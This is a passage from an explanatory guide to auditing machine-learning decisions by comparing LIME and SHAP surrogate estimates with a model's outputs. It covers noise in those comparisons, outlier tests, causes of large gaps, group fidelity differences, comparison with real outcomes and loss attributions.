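*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose the lowest acceptable fidelity, 0.75 in the paper's illustration. The software then searches for the largest box around the input being explained in which the surrogate meets that cut-off everywhere. Because the search relies on sampling, it can miss a small region where the surrogate fails. If that region fills 1% of the space searched, 500 uniform random queries have about a 0.7% chance of missing it.

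Another option is to set the cut-off by workload. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to score explanations and withhold the model's prediction when the score is too low. They suggest withholding either as many predictions as the people who take over those cases can handle, or a share equal to the proportion of poor explanations in the training data. Their definition of "poor" is also partly relative, since in tests on five datasets it included the 10% least faithful and the 10% least stable explanations.

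Those tests also suggest that the black box's confidence is a bad guide to where explanations fail. On a sleep dataset, ranking explanations by that confidence put a good one above a poor one only 24% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### How much of the gap is noise?

The simplest way to measure the noise is to repeat the explanation with new random seeds. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* does this ten times per case and measures the variance of LIME's weights. An auditor can do the same with the gap. If ten runs on one loan application give an average gap of 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.01, sampling noise doesn't explain the gap. If the standard deviation is 0.08, a single run might have shown a gap of 0.17 or 0.01, and the auditor should use more perturbations before interpreting the gap.

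With Kernel SHAP, the gap at the target is always zero, so the auditor has to repeat the calculation for coalitions. Covert and Lee also show how to estimate the noise in the attributions from a single run. While the main estimate accumulates, they calculate several independent estimates from smaller batches of samples. This adds almost nothing to the running time.

### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put an interval around each attribution. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, describe the black box's output on a perturbation z as

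output = φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + ε

The φ's are the attributions, and ε is an error with a bell-shaped distribution. Its variance is σ²/π(z), where π(z) is the perturbation's weight, so errors can be larger for perturbations with less weight. Bayesian statistics uses the perturbations and outputs to give a range of plausible values for each φ. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the attribution, if the assumptions hold. The centre of the range is the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP attribution.

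For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the intervals from 100 perturbations overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 perturbations, the intervals were narrower, and being female was clearly the most important feature.

The same quantities predict how many more perturbations a user needs. For 95% intervals the formula is

G = 4s² / [π̄ × (W / 1.96)²] − S

where

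- S is the number of perturbations already used,
- s² is, in essence, the weighted average of the squared gaps on them,
- π̄ is their average weight,
- W is the desired distance from the centre of the interval to either end. (Slack and colleagues call W the width, but in the formula it works as half the width.)

Suppose 200 perturbations give s² = 0.01 and π̄ = 0.5, and the auditor wants each attribution to within 0.02. The formula gives about 570 perturbations beyond the first 200. For a precision of 0.01, it gives about 2,870 beyond the first 200, which makes the total four times as large. The total also rises in proportion to s², so a black box that the linear surrogate fits badly needs more queries for the same precision.

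Slack and colleagues tested the formula on images of the handwritten digit 4. The number needed varied by image, from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. The intervals were close to the requested size.

They also tested whether the 95% intervals contain the right value about 95% of the time, by calculating intervals from 100 perturbations and counting how often these contained the attribution that 10,000 perturbations gave. On German credit data, 96.9% of BayesLIME's intervals did, and 89.6% of BayesSHAP's. Across all 13 sets of cases, BayesLIME ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% and BayesSHAP from 87.9% to 98.4%, so BayesSHAP's intervals are sometimes too narrow.

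In this test, the "true" attribution is the one in the best-fitting linear model. As the number of perturbations grows, the interval narrows to zero width around that value, even if a linear model is the wrong form for the black box. Instead, ε captures the misfit and converges to the linear model's error.

The error term can therefore reveal a wrong form, but only on the kinds of perturbations the method draws. In the sin(πx) example, the target and the replacement value give the same output, so the interval and the error term would both shrink to nearly zero. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not capture a highly non-linear black box.

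The error term also gives a rough limit for the gap. If s is 0.1, about 95% of outputs close to the target should lie within 0.2 of the estimate, so a gap of 0.09 would be ordinary and one of 0.35 would not. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, which they may not if, for example, the model is a random forest, whose output changes in steps.

### The LIME stability indices

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) measures agreement between repeated LIME runs with two scores from 0 to 100. One of them, the Variables Stability Index (VSI), takes the share of selected features that each pair of runs has in common and averages it over all pairs. If three runs select {duration, savings}, {duration, savings} and {duration, age}, the pairs share 100%, 50% and 50% of their features, so the VSI is 67.

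The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the weights across runs. Each run gives a 95% confidence interval for each selected feature's weight, and the index is the share of pairs of intervals that overlap, averaged over the features. Like BayesLIME's intervals, these account for the error from drawing a limited number of perturbations. Both estimate the weight in the best linear approximation, so neither accounts for the error from using a linear surrogate when that form is wrong.

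In Visani (2023), *Meaningful Insights*, a doctoral thesis, the scores for one Italian loan applicant depend heavily on LIME's settings. Each score comes from ten runs that select seven features:

| Kernel width | Ridge penalty | VSI | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 89.44 | 92.7 |
| 1.3 | 0.001 | 14.17 | 57.46 |

A VSI of 14 means that two runs shared about one feature in seven. That is lower than is possible with the 20 features the 2020 paper reports, because ten selections of seven from 20 must share at least two features per pair on average, for a VSI of at least about 29. Perhaps the software split some features into several columns.

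If two runs are equally precise and their 95% intervals are correct, the intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time. A CSI of 57 therefore suggests that the formula for the intervals understates the noise, and that the spread between actual runs is the safer measure. The CSI can also be misleadingly high, because very wide intervals overlap easily even when the weights are noisy.

Visani found that widening the kernel makes LIME more stable but lowers its R-squared, so an auditor who removes noise this way may worsen the fit. In OptiLIME, a method from Visani's thesis, the user sets a target R-squared and the algorithm finds the widest kernel that reaches it. The thesis uses targets of 0.9 for medical data and 0.8 for loans, and both are matters of judgement.

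### Comparison with ordinary cases

Once the auditor knows that a gap isn't noise, they need to find out whether it is unusual. For this they need a reference set of ordinary cases that the model handles well. For a lender, these might be applications of a familiar type, for which past scores matched repayment rates and loan officers found the reasons sensible. The auditor calculates the gap for each reference case, using the same settings as for the case in question.

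A method from statistics turns the comparison into a number. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study how to test whether new cases belong with a reference set. Applied to gaps, the usual formula is

p = (1 + number of reference gaps at least as large) / (1 + number of reference gaps)

If three of 199 reference cases have gaps at least as large as the new case's, p is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02. When the new case comes from the same population as the reference cases, p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

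A 5% false-flag rate allows about 500 false flags over 10,000 decisions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore recommends controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The standard procedure sorts the p-values of all m cases, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than k × q / m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values. Here q is the highest false discovery rate the auditor will accept.

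The procedure needs a large reference set. With 199 reference cases, no p-value can be below 0.005, so for 10,000 decisions and a q of 20%, the procedure flags either nothing or at least 250 of them. With 9,999 reference cases, it can flag as few as five.

All the p-values depend on the same reference set, so they are not independent. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works, but the guarantee is an average over possible reference sets, so the procedure can do worse with an unlucky one. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives limits on the share of false flags that hold for many thresholds at once, so the auditor can choose a threshold after seeing the results.

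In all of this work, a flag counts as false if the case belongs with the reference set. A correct flag may still mark a good decision about an unusual applicant. If the reference cases share a fault with the cases under review, the gaps it causes will look normal.

### Most flagged cases may be sound

Even a fairly good check produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 decisions are faulty, and that the check flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the rest:

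| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged decisions (about 7.5%) are faulty. The flag is still useful for deciding where to look, because a reviewer with time for 100 cases would find seven or eight faults among flagged decisions but only about one in a random sample.

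A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more faults. If it flagged 1% of the sound decisions and still caught 80 faults, about 45% of the flagged cases would be faulty. If it caught only 40, the figure would be 29%, and it would miss 60 faults. The auditor can estimate the false-alarm rate from the reference set, but the share of faults caught is harder to estimate because that requires cases with known faults.

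### Thresholds in audit frameworks and bank supervision

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, August 2026) gives explanations a "Trust Score" but doesn't state what score would pass. The score is a weighted average of two measures, with the weights left to the user's judgement. One measures how little an explanation changes when noise is added to the input, and the other tests whether the features the explanation ranks highest matter to the model. LIME and SHAP explanations of six models of malnutrition in Madagascar scored between 0.640 and 0.871, using 30 test cases from a dataset of 253 records.

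The second measure also appears to be reversed. Its formula is 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|. If removing the top features cuts the output from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is 0.25, and if the output barely moves, the score is close to 1. But Ralinirina and colleagues read a score near 1 as proof that the features matter. A threshold based on this score could favor explanations that list irrelevant features.

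American bank supervisors once had a rule much like the check described here. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. They advised banks to compare a model's output with benchmarks, such as another firm's model or credit bureau data, and wrote that "Discrepancies between the model output and benchmarks should trigger investigation" (OCC, 2011). They added that a difference does not necessarily mean the model is wrong, and that a good match can give false comfort.

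A LIME or SHAP surrogate is a weaker benchmark than those because it learns from the black box's outputs, while another firm's model makes its own prediction. The 2011 guidance on sensitivity analysis is a closer precedent. It noted that unexpectedly large changes in output after small changes in input could indicate an unstable model, and it recommended varying several inputs together to find unexpected interactions.

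The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance, SR 11-7, on April 17, 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded its own copy the same day. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, drops the sentence about triggering an investigation. It mentions benchmarking and interpretability measures only as options that may be practical for some models. Its section on vendors' models also omits the extra benchmarking and sensitivity analysis that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues described.

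The new guidance sets no numerical limits. It refers to deviations outside the bank's own "established performance thresholds", which concern model error, not the gap between a surrogate and a model. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, which is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, but the OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use it.

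## What can cause a large gap, and how is the cause found?

A large gap can come from a mistake in the checking set-up, a surrogate too simple to follow sound behaviour, an input unlike the training data, or a real fault in the black box, such as an abrupt step or a hidden rule. The size of the gap doesn't show which, so the auditor has to test for each cause, starting with the cheapest tests:

| Test | What the result suggests |
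|---|---|
| 1. Check the set-up | If the gap disappears, the auditor was comparing the wrong numbers |
| 2. Repeat with new seeds | If the gap varies widely, there were too few perturbations |
| 3. Narrow the neighbourhood | A curve's gap shrinks steadily, while a step's gap shrinks slowly and then vanishes |
| 4. Fit to real neighbouring records | If the gap shrinks, much of it came from unrealistic inputs |
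| 5. Allow interactions | If the gap shrinks, some features act in combination |
| 6. Vary one or two features directly | The outputs show the step or rule itself |

These tests can expose unusual behaviour, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether it is a fault. If a lender's model gives very low scores to everyone under 18, the scores may reflect the law rather than a fault.

### Check the set-up

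SHAP's attributions and base value must add up to the model's output, which provides a useful test of the set-up. For tree models, the SHAP package checks this sum by default and raises an error if it doesn't match. In 2021, one user got a sum of about 26 trillion for an output of about 106,000. Since exact attributions always add up, such an error points to the data, the settings or the software rather than to strange behaviour in the model. One check suggested in the error message is whether the data has the same shape as the training data.

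The check currently runs only when SHAP explains the model's raw output, before any conversion to a probability. Auditors who explain probabilities have to do the addition themselves.

Auditors can easily compare log-odds with probabilities by accident. If Charlie's model were an XGBoost classifier, SHAP's sum would by default be the log-odds, 0.41, and an auditor who compared it with the probability of 0.60 would report a gap of −0.19. The mistake would be hard to notice because both numbers lie between 0 and 1. Converting the sum to a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.41), or 0.60, which removes the gap.

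The *SHAP reference* in the manual for DataRobot, a commercial machine-learning platform, lists other adjustments that SHAP leaves out. A model may cap its predictions, for example by setting negative ones to zero. It may also multiply them by an "exposure". Suppose an insurer's model predicts 0.2 claims a year for a policy that lasts six months. With an exposure of 0.5, the final prediction is 0.1, but the attributions still describe the full-year figure. To reproduce the prediction, the auditor has to apply the same adjustments to SHAP's sum, in the same order as the model.

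A large gap can also have more ordinary causes. The SHAP documentation says that the attributions and predictions must come from the same records in the same order. SHAP also requires neural networks to be out of training mode, because that mode changes how some layers behave. For example, dropout layers randomly switch off parts of the network during training.

The error can also come from SHAP's own code. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), a March 2025 release fixed an integer overflow and an overly tight tolerance, both of which had caused failed checks. A May 2026 release fixed a bug in the graphics-card version of Tree SHAP that could send records with missing values down the wrong branch of a tree. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* recommends the same kind of sum for catching faulty implementations of DeepLIFT/SHAP, a related method for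 neural networks. A correct implementation should give a difference of zero, apart from rounding.

LIME has no such equation, so the auditor needs another check, such as running the target through the checking code and comparing the output with the one the lender recorded. If they differ, the code may be using another version of the model or preparing the data differently, perhaps by sending income in dollars to a model that takes it in thousands.

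Rounding can even produce what looks like an abrupt step in a model's output. XGBoost stores numbers with 32 bits, while the programming language R uses 64. *Float precision at split boundaries* explains that, as a result, a value very close to a tree's split point may go left in one system and right in the other. The two outputs could then differ noticeably even though the model and the record are the same.

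### Repeat the fit, then narrow the neighbourhood

If the gap persists across several runs with new seeds, the auditor can refit the surrogate on smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. Two made-up black boxes, each with one feature, show what to look for. The first returns x², and its target is at x = 1. The second returns 0.7 above a threshold and 0.3 below it, and its target is 0.2 above the threshold. In both cases, the perturbations are spread evenly around the target, and the surrogate is the best-fitting line.

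| Distance covered on each side | Gap for the curve | Gap for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | −0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.021 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0 |

Halving the distance cuts the gap to a quarter for the curve. For the step, the gap shrinks slowly at first and vanishes once the neighbourhood no longer reaches the threshold. The distance at which it vanishes shows how far away the step is.

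Narrowing the kernel can raise LIME's error before lowering it. When Shrestha and colleagues narrowed the kernel for a neural network trained on credit data, the error fell from 0.650 at the default width to 0.269 at a width of 1 and 0.032 at 0.1. But for a naive Bayes model (a simple classifier that treats features as independent) trained on liver patients, the error was only 0.025 at the default width, then rose to 0.449 at 0.3 and fell to 0.047 at 0.1. The model's output was probably almost constant over most of the wide neighbourhood but changed sharply close to the patients' data points, which an auditor who tried only the default width would have missed.

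### Use real neighbouring records

Some gaps arise because LIME or SHAP queries the black box on combinations of values that never occur together. The auditor can test for this by fitting the surrogate to real records similar to the target. In Burger's census experiment, using real records instead of LIME's sampler cut the average gap at the target by about half. If a gap remains with real records, the irregular behaviour affects cases the model receives in practice.

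Sometimes the target is unlike any of the training records. The auditor can check this by comparing the target's distance from its nearest training records with the same distance for ordinary cases. If the target is unusually far away, the black box is extrapolating, and its past accuracy is weak evidence that this output is right. The model may have no faulty rule, but a person should still review the decision. This test requires access to the training records, so an auditor who can only query the model can't run it.

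Neighbouring records can also show where to look next. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares each record's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours and calls the average similarity "regularity", where 1 means the explanations match. If Charlie's neighbours have explanations similar to each other's but different from Charlie's, the model's behaviour probably changes somewhere between them and Charlie. But low similarity is normal for some models and data. With ordinary linear surrogates, the average was 0.976 for house prices and 0.654 for images of handwritten digits.

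### Allow interactions

A constructed example shows why an auditor needs to look for features that act in combination. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant this score:

score = 0.5 + 0.1a + 0.1b, with 0.4 subtracted if a and b are both 1

Here a is 1 for applicants with savings and b is 1 for applicants who own a home. Savings or a home alone raises the score, but a hidden rule penalises applicants who have both. If the four combinations have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is 0.6 − 0.1a − 0.1b.

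| Savings (a) | Home (b) | Score | Linear estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |

The surrogate gives both features the wrong sign. An applicant with savings and no home would read that the savings lowered the score by 0.1, when they raised it by 0.1. The negative sign is right only for applicants who also have the other asset, and for them the true effect is −0.3.

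The estimate is off by 0.1 for everyone, so the gaps don't show whom the rule affects. A rule that instead subtracted 0.4 from applicants with neither savings nor a home would produce the same four gaps.

Narrowing the neighbourhood makes this worse. Suppose the target is an applicant with both assets, and each perturbation's weight is divided by ten for every feature that differs from the target. The gap at the target falls to 0.003, while the gap for people with neither asset grows to 0.33. The auditor would find almost no gap for the target, even though that applicant lost 0.4.

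Adding the product ab to the surrogate solves the problem:

estimate = 0.5 + 0.1a + 0.1b − 0.4ab

The product is 1 only if the applicant has both assets, so its coefficient is the penalty. All four gaps are now zero, but this is weak evidence because an equation with four coefficients can match any four numbers. A close fit would be better evidence in a model with more features, where the same equation would have to hold for many other combinations.

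For tree models, SHAP can also calculate interaction values. They form a table with each feature's own effect on the diagonal and the joint effects elsewhere. For an applicant with both assets, compared with one who has neither, the values are:

| | Savings | Home | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Home | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Each row adds up to the feature's ordinary attribution, which hides the rule. The two joint effects add up to the penalty of −0.4.

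Ten features form 45 possible pairs, and 50 form 1,225. The more pairs an auditor tries, the more will seem important by chance, so any promising pair needs a test on new inputs. A surrogate that allows only pairs can also miss a rule that depends on three features.

### Vary one or two features directly

The most direct test is to query the model itself, without a surrogate. To check the pair in the example, the auditor submits the same application with each of the four combinations of savings and home ownership. The score rises by 0.1 when either asset appears alone and falls to 0.3 when both appear, so the rule is obvious.

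Numerical features take more queries. Suppose a 12-month loan scores 0.60 and an otherwise identical 36-month loan scores 0.35. If the score drops in a single step, the auditor can locate the drop to the nearest month in at most five queries by testing the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. Querying all 25 durations takes longer but also shows whether the score falls gradually or in several steps.

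Testing two such features together would take 625 queries, so it helps to narrow down which features to test. Good candidates are pairs whose product has a large coefficient and features with large Shapley residuals. The auditor also has to keep the altered applications realistic, or they may find a step that no real applicant could reach.

### Richer surrogates

Some recent methods build curves and interactions into the surrogate. HF-LIME (Shrestha et al., December 2025) uses hinge functions, which are flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other. For example, max(0, duration − 24) is zero up to 24 months and then rises by 1 for each extra month. Multiplying hinge functions together lets the surrogate represent interactions.

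HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's across five datasets, three types of black box and six kernel widths. Much of the improvement came from drawing the perturbations close to the target. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way and fits a linear surrogate, reduced the error by 47% relative to LIME. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's.

The comparison favoured both newer methods over LIME because the test inputs came from the same distribution as those methods' perturbations. HF-LIME also didn't always have the lowest error. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, its error at the default width was 0.287, compared with 0.228 for LEMON.

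The explanations are harder to read because a feature may have several thresholds and slopes instead of one weight. Shrestha and colleagues say that hinge models are about as interpretable as linear ones, but they report no test with readers. They get one number per feature by adding the coefficients of all terms that involve it. This sum omits the thresholds, which an auditor looking for a step most needs to know.

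NDT-LIME, the method in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (March 2026), starts with an ordinary decision tree. It then replaces the tree's yes-or-no splits with gradual ones and adjusts them all together. With a neural network as the black box, it had a higher R-squared than a linear surrogate on seven of eight datasets. These four show the range:

| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
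|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieved most of the improvement and would be easier to read. On Ames Housing, the linear surrogate was the best of the three, so a more complex surrogate doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

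NDT-LIME takes more computation, and its explanations can vary more between runs. On the handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations was 0.980 with a linear surrogate and 0.816 with NDT-LIME. The paper argues that this variety may help users find a more faithful explanation, but the variation also makes it harder for an auditor to tell a real difference from noise. Users can still trace a path of rules through the tree, but a case close to a gradual split partly follows both branches, so a single path doesn't fully account for the estimate.

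For an audit, a richer surrogate works best alongside a linear one. If only the richer one fits, its extra terms suggest what the linear one missed. Used alone, the richer one might copy a hidden rule so well that it leaves no gap to investigate.

### When the surrogate fits some groups worse than others

Gaps can also be consistently larger for one group of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often LIME's surrogates agreed with a black box's yes-or-no predictions. The table shows how far agreement for the worst-fitted group fell below the overall average, in percentage points:

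| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Overall fidelity was above 85% for every model, so the average did not show the 21-point shortfall. The worst-fitted group was not always the smallest. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the differences tended to be smaller for logistic regression because its form is closer to LIME's linear surrogate.

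SHAP showed no differences when it used all the features, because its local accuracy property guarantees this. Limiting the number of features produced differences for SHAP and increased them for LIME. Refitting LIME with extra weight on the perturbations it had got wrong reduced the differences for the neural networks on three of the four datasets, but didn't remove them.

A group difference in the gaps can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

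(surrogate's difference between groups) − (black box's difference between groups) = (average gap in group 1) − (average gap in group 2)

where each difference on the left is between the groups' average predictions. Suppose a black box gives men an average score of 0.60 and women 0.50. If the surrogate overestimates men's scores by 0.01 on average and women's by 0.06, its own averages are 0.61 and 0.56. The surrogate then shows a difference of 0.05, when the real one is 0.10. Only the average signed gap matters here, so overestimates and underestimates within a group can cancel out.

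Poor fidelity for a group does not show that the model is biased against it. In a study by Balagopalan and colleagues, a logistic regression predicted death in intensive care at rates that differed by only about 1 percentage point between men and women. But when they imitated it with a small decision tree fitted to all patients, the tree's AUC differed between the sexes by 8.1 points. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that worse explanations for a group can come from bias in the model or from the explanation method's own assumptions.

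Equal fidelity doesn't show that a model is fair, either. If a model penalizes only women, a surrogate can copy that penalty and match the model's output for everyone.

Making the black box fairer reduced the differences in most of Balagopalan and colleagues' tests. For the bar exam model, the average difference in agreement between racial groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8 with a decision tree as the surrogate. But when they pushed that model close to equal pass rates, it predicted that over 99% of students would pass, so almost any surrogate could copy it.

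Lower fidelity could still harm people. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relied on a model and its explanations, and found that larger fidelity differences between men and women led to larger differences in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They based the officer's behaviour on earlier studies of a different task, so the simulation is weak evidence about real admissions.

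*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes a hypothesis test to check whether average fidelity really differs between groups. If it does, a single threshold for the gap will flag the poorly fitted group more often, even if the model treats everyone equally well. Comparing each case with reference cases from its own group avoids this but could hide a fault that affects the whole group, so the auditor should compare each case with both the single threshold and its own group.

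The training data is a good place to look for the cause. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) created artificial datasets with different problems and measured LIME's fidelity for each group. Giving one group fewer training records, or leaving out a relevant feature, had relatively little effect on the gap between groups. The gap was much larger when a group's training records didn't resemble its test records, or when the link between features and outcomes was different for that group. An auditor who finds a group with low fidelity should therefore compare its recent cases with the records used to train the model.

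## What if the estimate matches the output but the output is not what was expected?

A good surrogate copies the black box's faults, so a small gap between its estimate and the model's output is no evidence that the output is right. To judge whether the output is right, the auditor needs information from outside the model, either records of what happened or knowledge of the field. If neither is available yet, a change in the attributions over time can at least show that the model is now handling different cases.

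### Good imitation, poor prediction

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures how closely a linear surrogate g can imitate a neural network f across a whole dataset. The linearity score is the R-squared of g against the network's outputs, so a score near 1 means that the network behaves almost like a linear model.

For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. Eshbaugh then compared three models with the actual costs:

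| Model | R-squared against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

The surrogate imitated the network well but predicted the costs worse than an ordinary linear model. Some shortfall was inevitable, because the ordinary model is by definition the linear model that best fits the costs in its training records. But the shortfall of 0.11 is oddly large. If both linear models were fitted and scored on the same records, it would be the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. The network's total error is only 0.13, and a well-trained network would rarely leave so much easily removable error. Differences between the fitting and scoring records may explain some of the shortfall.

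An experiment with Californian house values is more useful to an auditor. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict these values using only data from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on that range and on both extremes. The errors are root mean squared errors against the real values.

| Homes tested | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
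| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

An auditor who relied on fidelity would have investigated the low-income homes, where the network predicted almost as well as usual. The network's error was nearly 80% larger for high-income homes than for those in the middle range, and even the surrogate predicted better there, but the linearity score had barely changed.

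These surrogates cover a whole dataset. A local surrogate may fit more closely, but its fidelity can't reveal model error either.

### Comparing the model with real outcomes

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) audit risk scores without querying the model. They need records of each person's features, the score the person received, and what happened later. They use these records to train a mimic model to predict the score and an outcome model to predict what happened.

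Both are models that people can read, with one curve for each feature and, if needed, a term for each pair:

prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Since the two models have the same form and are trained on data from the same people, the auditor can subtract one curve from the other. If the mimic's age curve is above the outcome model's at age 30, the black box assigns 30-year-olds more risk than the outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues retrain both models on many resampled versions of the data to get a 95% confidence interval for each difference. Each interval covers only one value of one feature, so an auditor who checks hundreds of values should expect some false differences.

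The two models also have to be on the same scale. The Chicago police's score, for example, was weakly related to risk below 350 and strongly related above it. In such cases, Tan and colleagues first transform the score so that it rises linearly with the log-odds of the outcome. This assumes that the score was well calibrated, so the comparison can show that the score is wrong for one group relative to others, but not that it is too low for everyone.

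They first tested the method on two scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a rule for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. Using 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic recovered these three weights and gave every other feature zero. This was an easy test because the rule was a simple sum.

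The other was the Chicago score, which estimates a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The data had 16 features, and the police said they used eight of them. The mimic relied on those eight and gave no importance to the rest, which included race and sex. Some of the unused features were informative in the outcome model.

Tan and colleagues then turned to two scores whose workings they didn't know. For COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants, the mimic and outcome models agreed about the number of prior offences and about ages 20 to 70. They disagreed elsewhere:

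- COMPAS gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the outcomes suggested that their risk was among the highest.
- It rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the outcomes warranted.
- It rated women as too risky and men as not risky enough.

The last score came from Lending Club, an online lender. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years. Lending Club's score showed the same pattern but much more weakly, perhaps because the company was slow to update its model.

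None of these differences proves a fault. Only 3% of the people in the COMPAS data were aged 18 to 20, so both models had little data on that age group. The black box may also have used features that the auditor doesn't have. Tan and colleagues test for this by checking whether the mimic and outcome models make their largest errors on the same people, as they would if both lacked the same useful feature. For COMPAS, the correlation between the errors was between 0.10 and 0.13, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. For the other three scores, it was close to zero.

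The COMPAS mimic was also inaccurate, with a typical error of about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. A random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data barely helped, so missing features are a likelier cause than a small sample. The findings about race and gender are therefore worth investigating, but the mimic is too inaccurate to confirm them. Tan and colleagues point out that the outcomes may also be biased because of historical discrimination against African Americans.

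One recommendation is to give the mimic model protected features such as race, even if the black box doesn't use them. A lender's model can learn a racial bias through income or education, and leaving race out of the audit makes that bias harder to see.

### Explaining the error instead of the output

SHAP can also explain a model's loss, a measure of its error on one case, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. The calculation is the same, except that a coalition's value is the average loss instead of the average output. A negative attribution means the feature made the prediction more accurate, and a positive one means it made the prediction less accurate.

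Suppose a hospital's model predicts that an operation will take 100 minutes in room 6, where surgeons do the longer procedures, and 60 minutes in any other room. Half of the background records are from room 6. An operation in room 6 takes 100 minutes, but since a software update, the hospital's system has recorded room 6 as another room.

| | Room recorded correctly | Room recorded wrongly |
|---|---|---|
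| Prediction | 100 | 60 |
| Average prediction, room unknown | 80 | 80 |
| Attribution for the output | +20 | −20 |
| Squared error | 0 | 1,600 |
| Average squared error, room unknown | 800 | 800 |
| Attribution for the loss | −800 | +800 |

In both columns, the base value and the attribution for the output add up exactly to the prediction, so the gap is zero. An attribution of −20 would also look normal, since most rooms are used for shorter operations. The attribution for the loss changes sign, which shows that the room number used to reduce the model's error and now increases it.

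*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) tried this on past hospital records, with a model that predicts how long procedures take. To simulate deployment, the researchers trained the model on the first year of data and used it to make predictions for the following years. They deliberately swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, because most procedures took place in other rooms, but the loss attribution for room 6 changed clearly when the swap began.

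The method also found two problems that nobody had planted. A sudden jump in the loss attribution for general anaesthesia revealed a temporary fault in the hospital's records that had gone unnoticed. The attribution for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, rose gradually because what the model had learned about the length of procedures for it was going out of date.

This is some of the best evidence that SHAP can expose real faults, but it comes from one hospital dataset, and the check requires the true outcomes. A hospital knows by the end of the day how long an operation took, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and by then the model may have made thousands of bad decisions.

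### Changes in attributions over time

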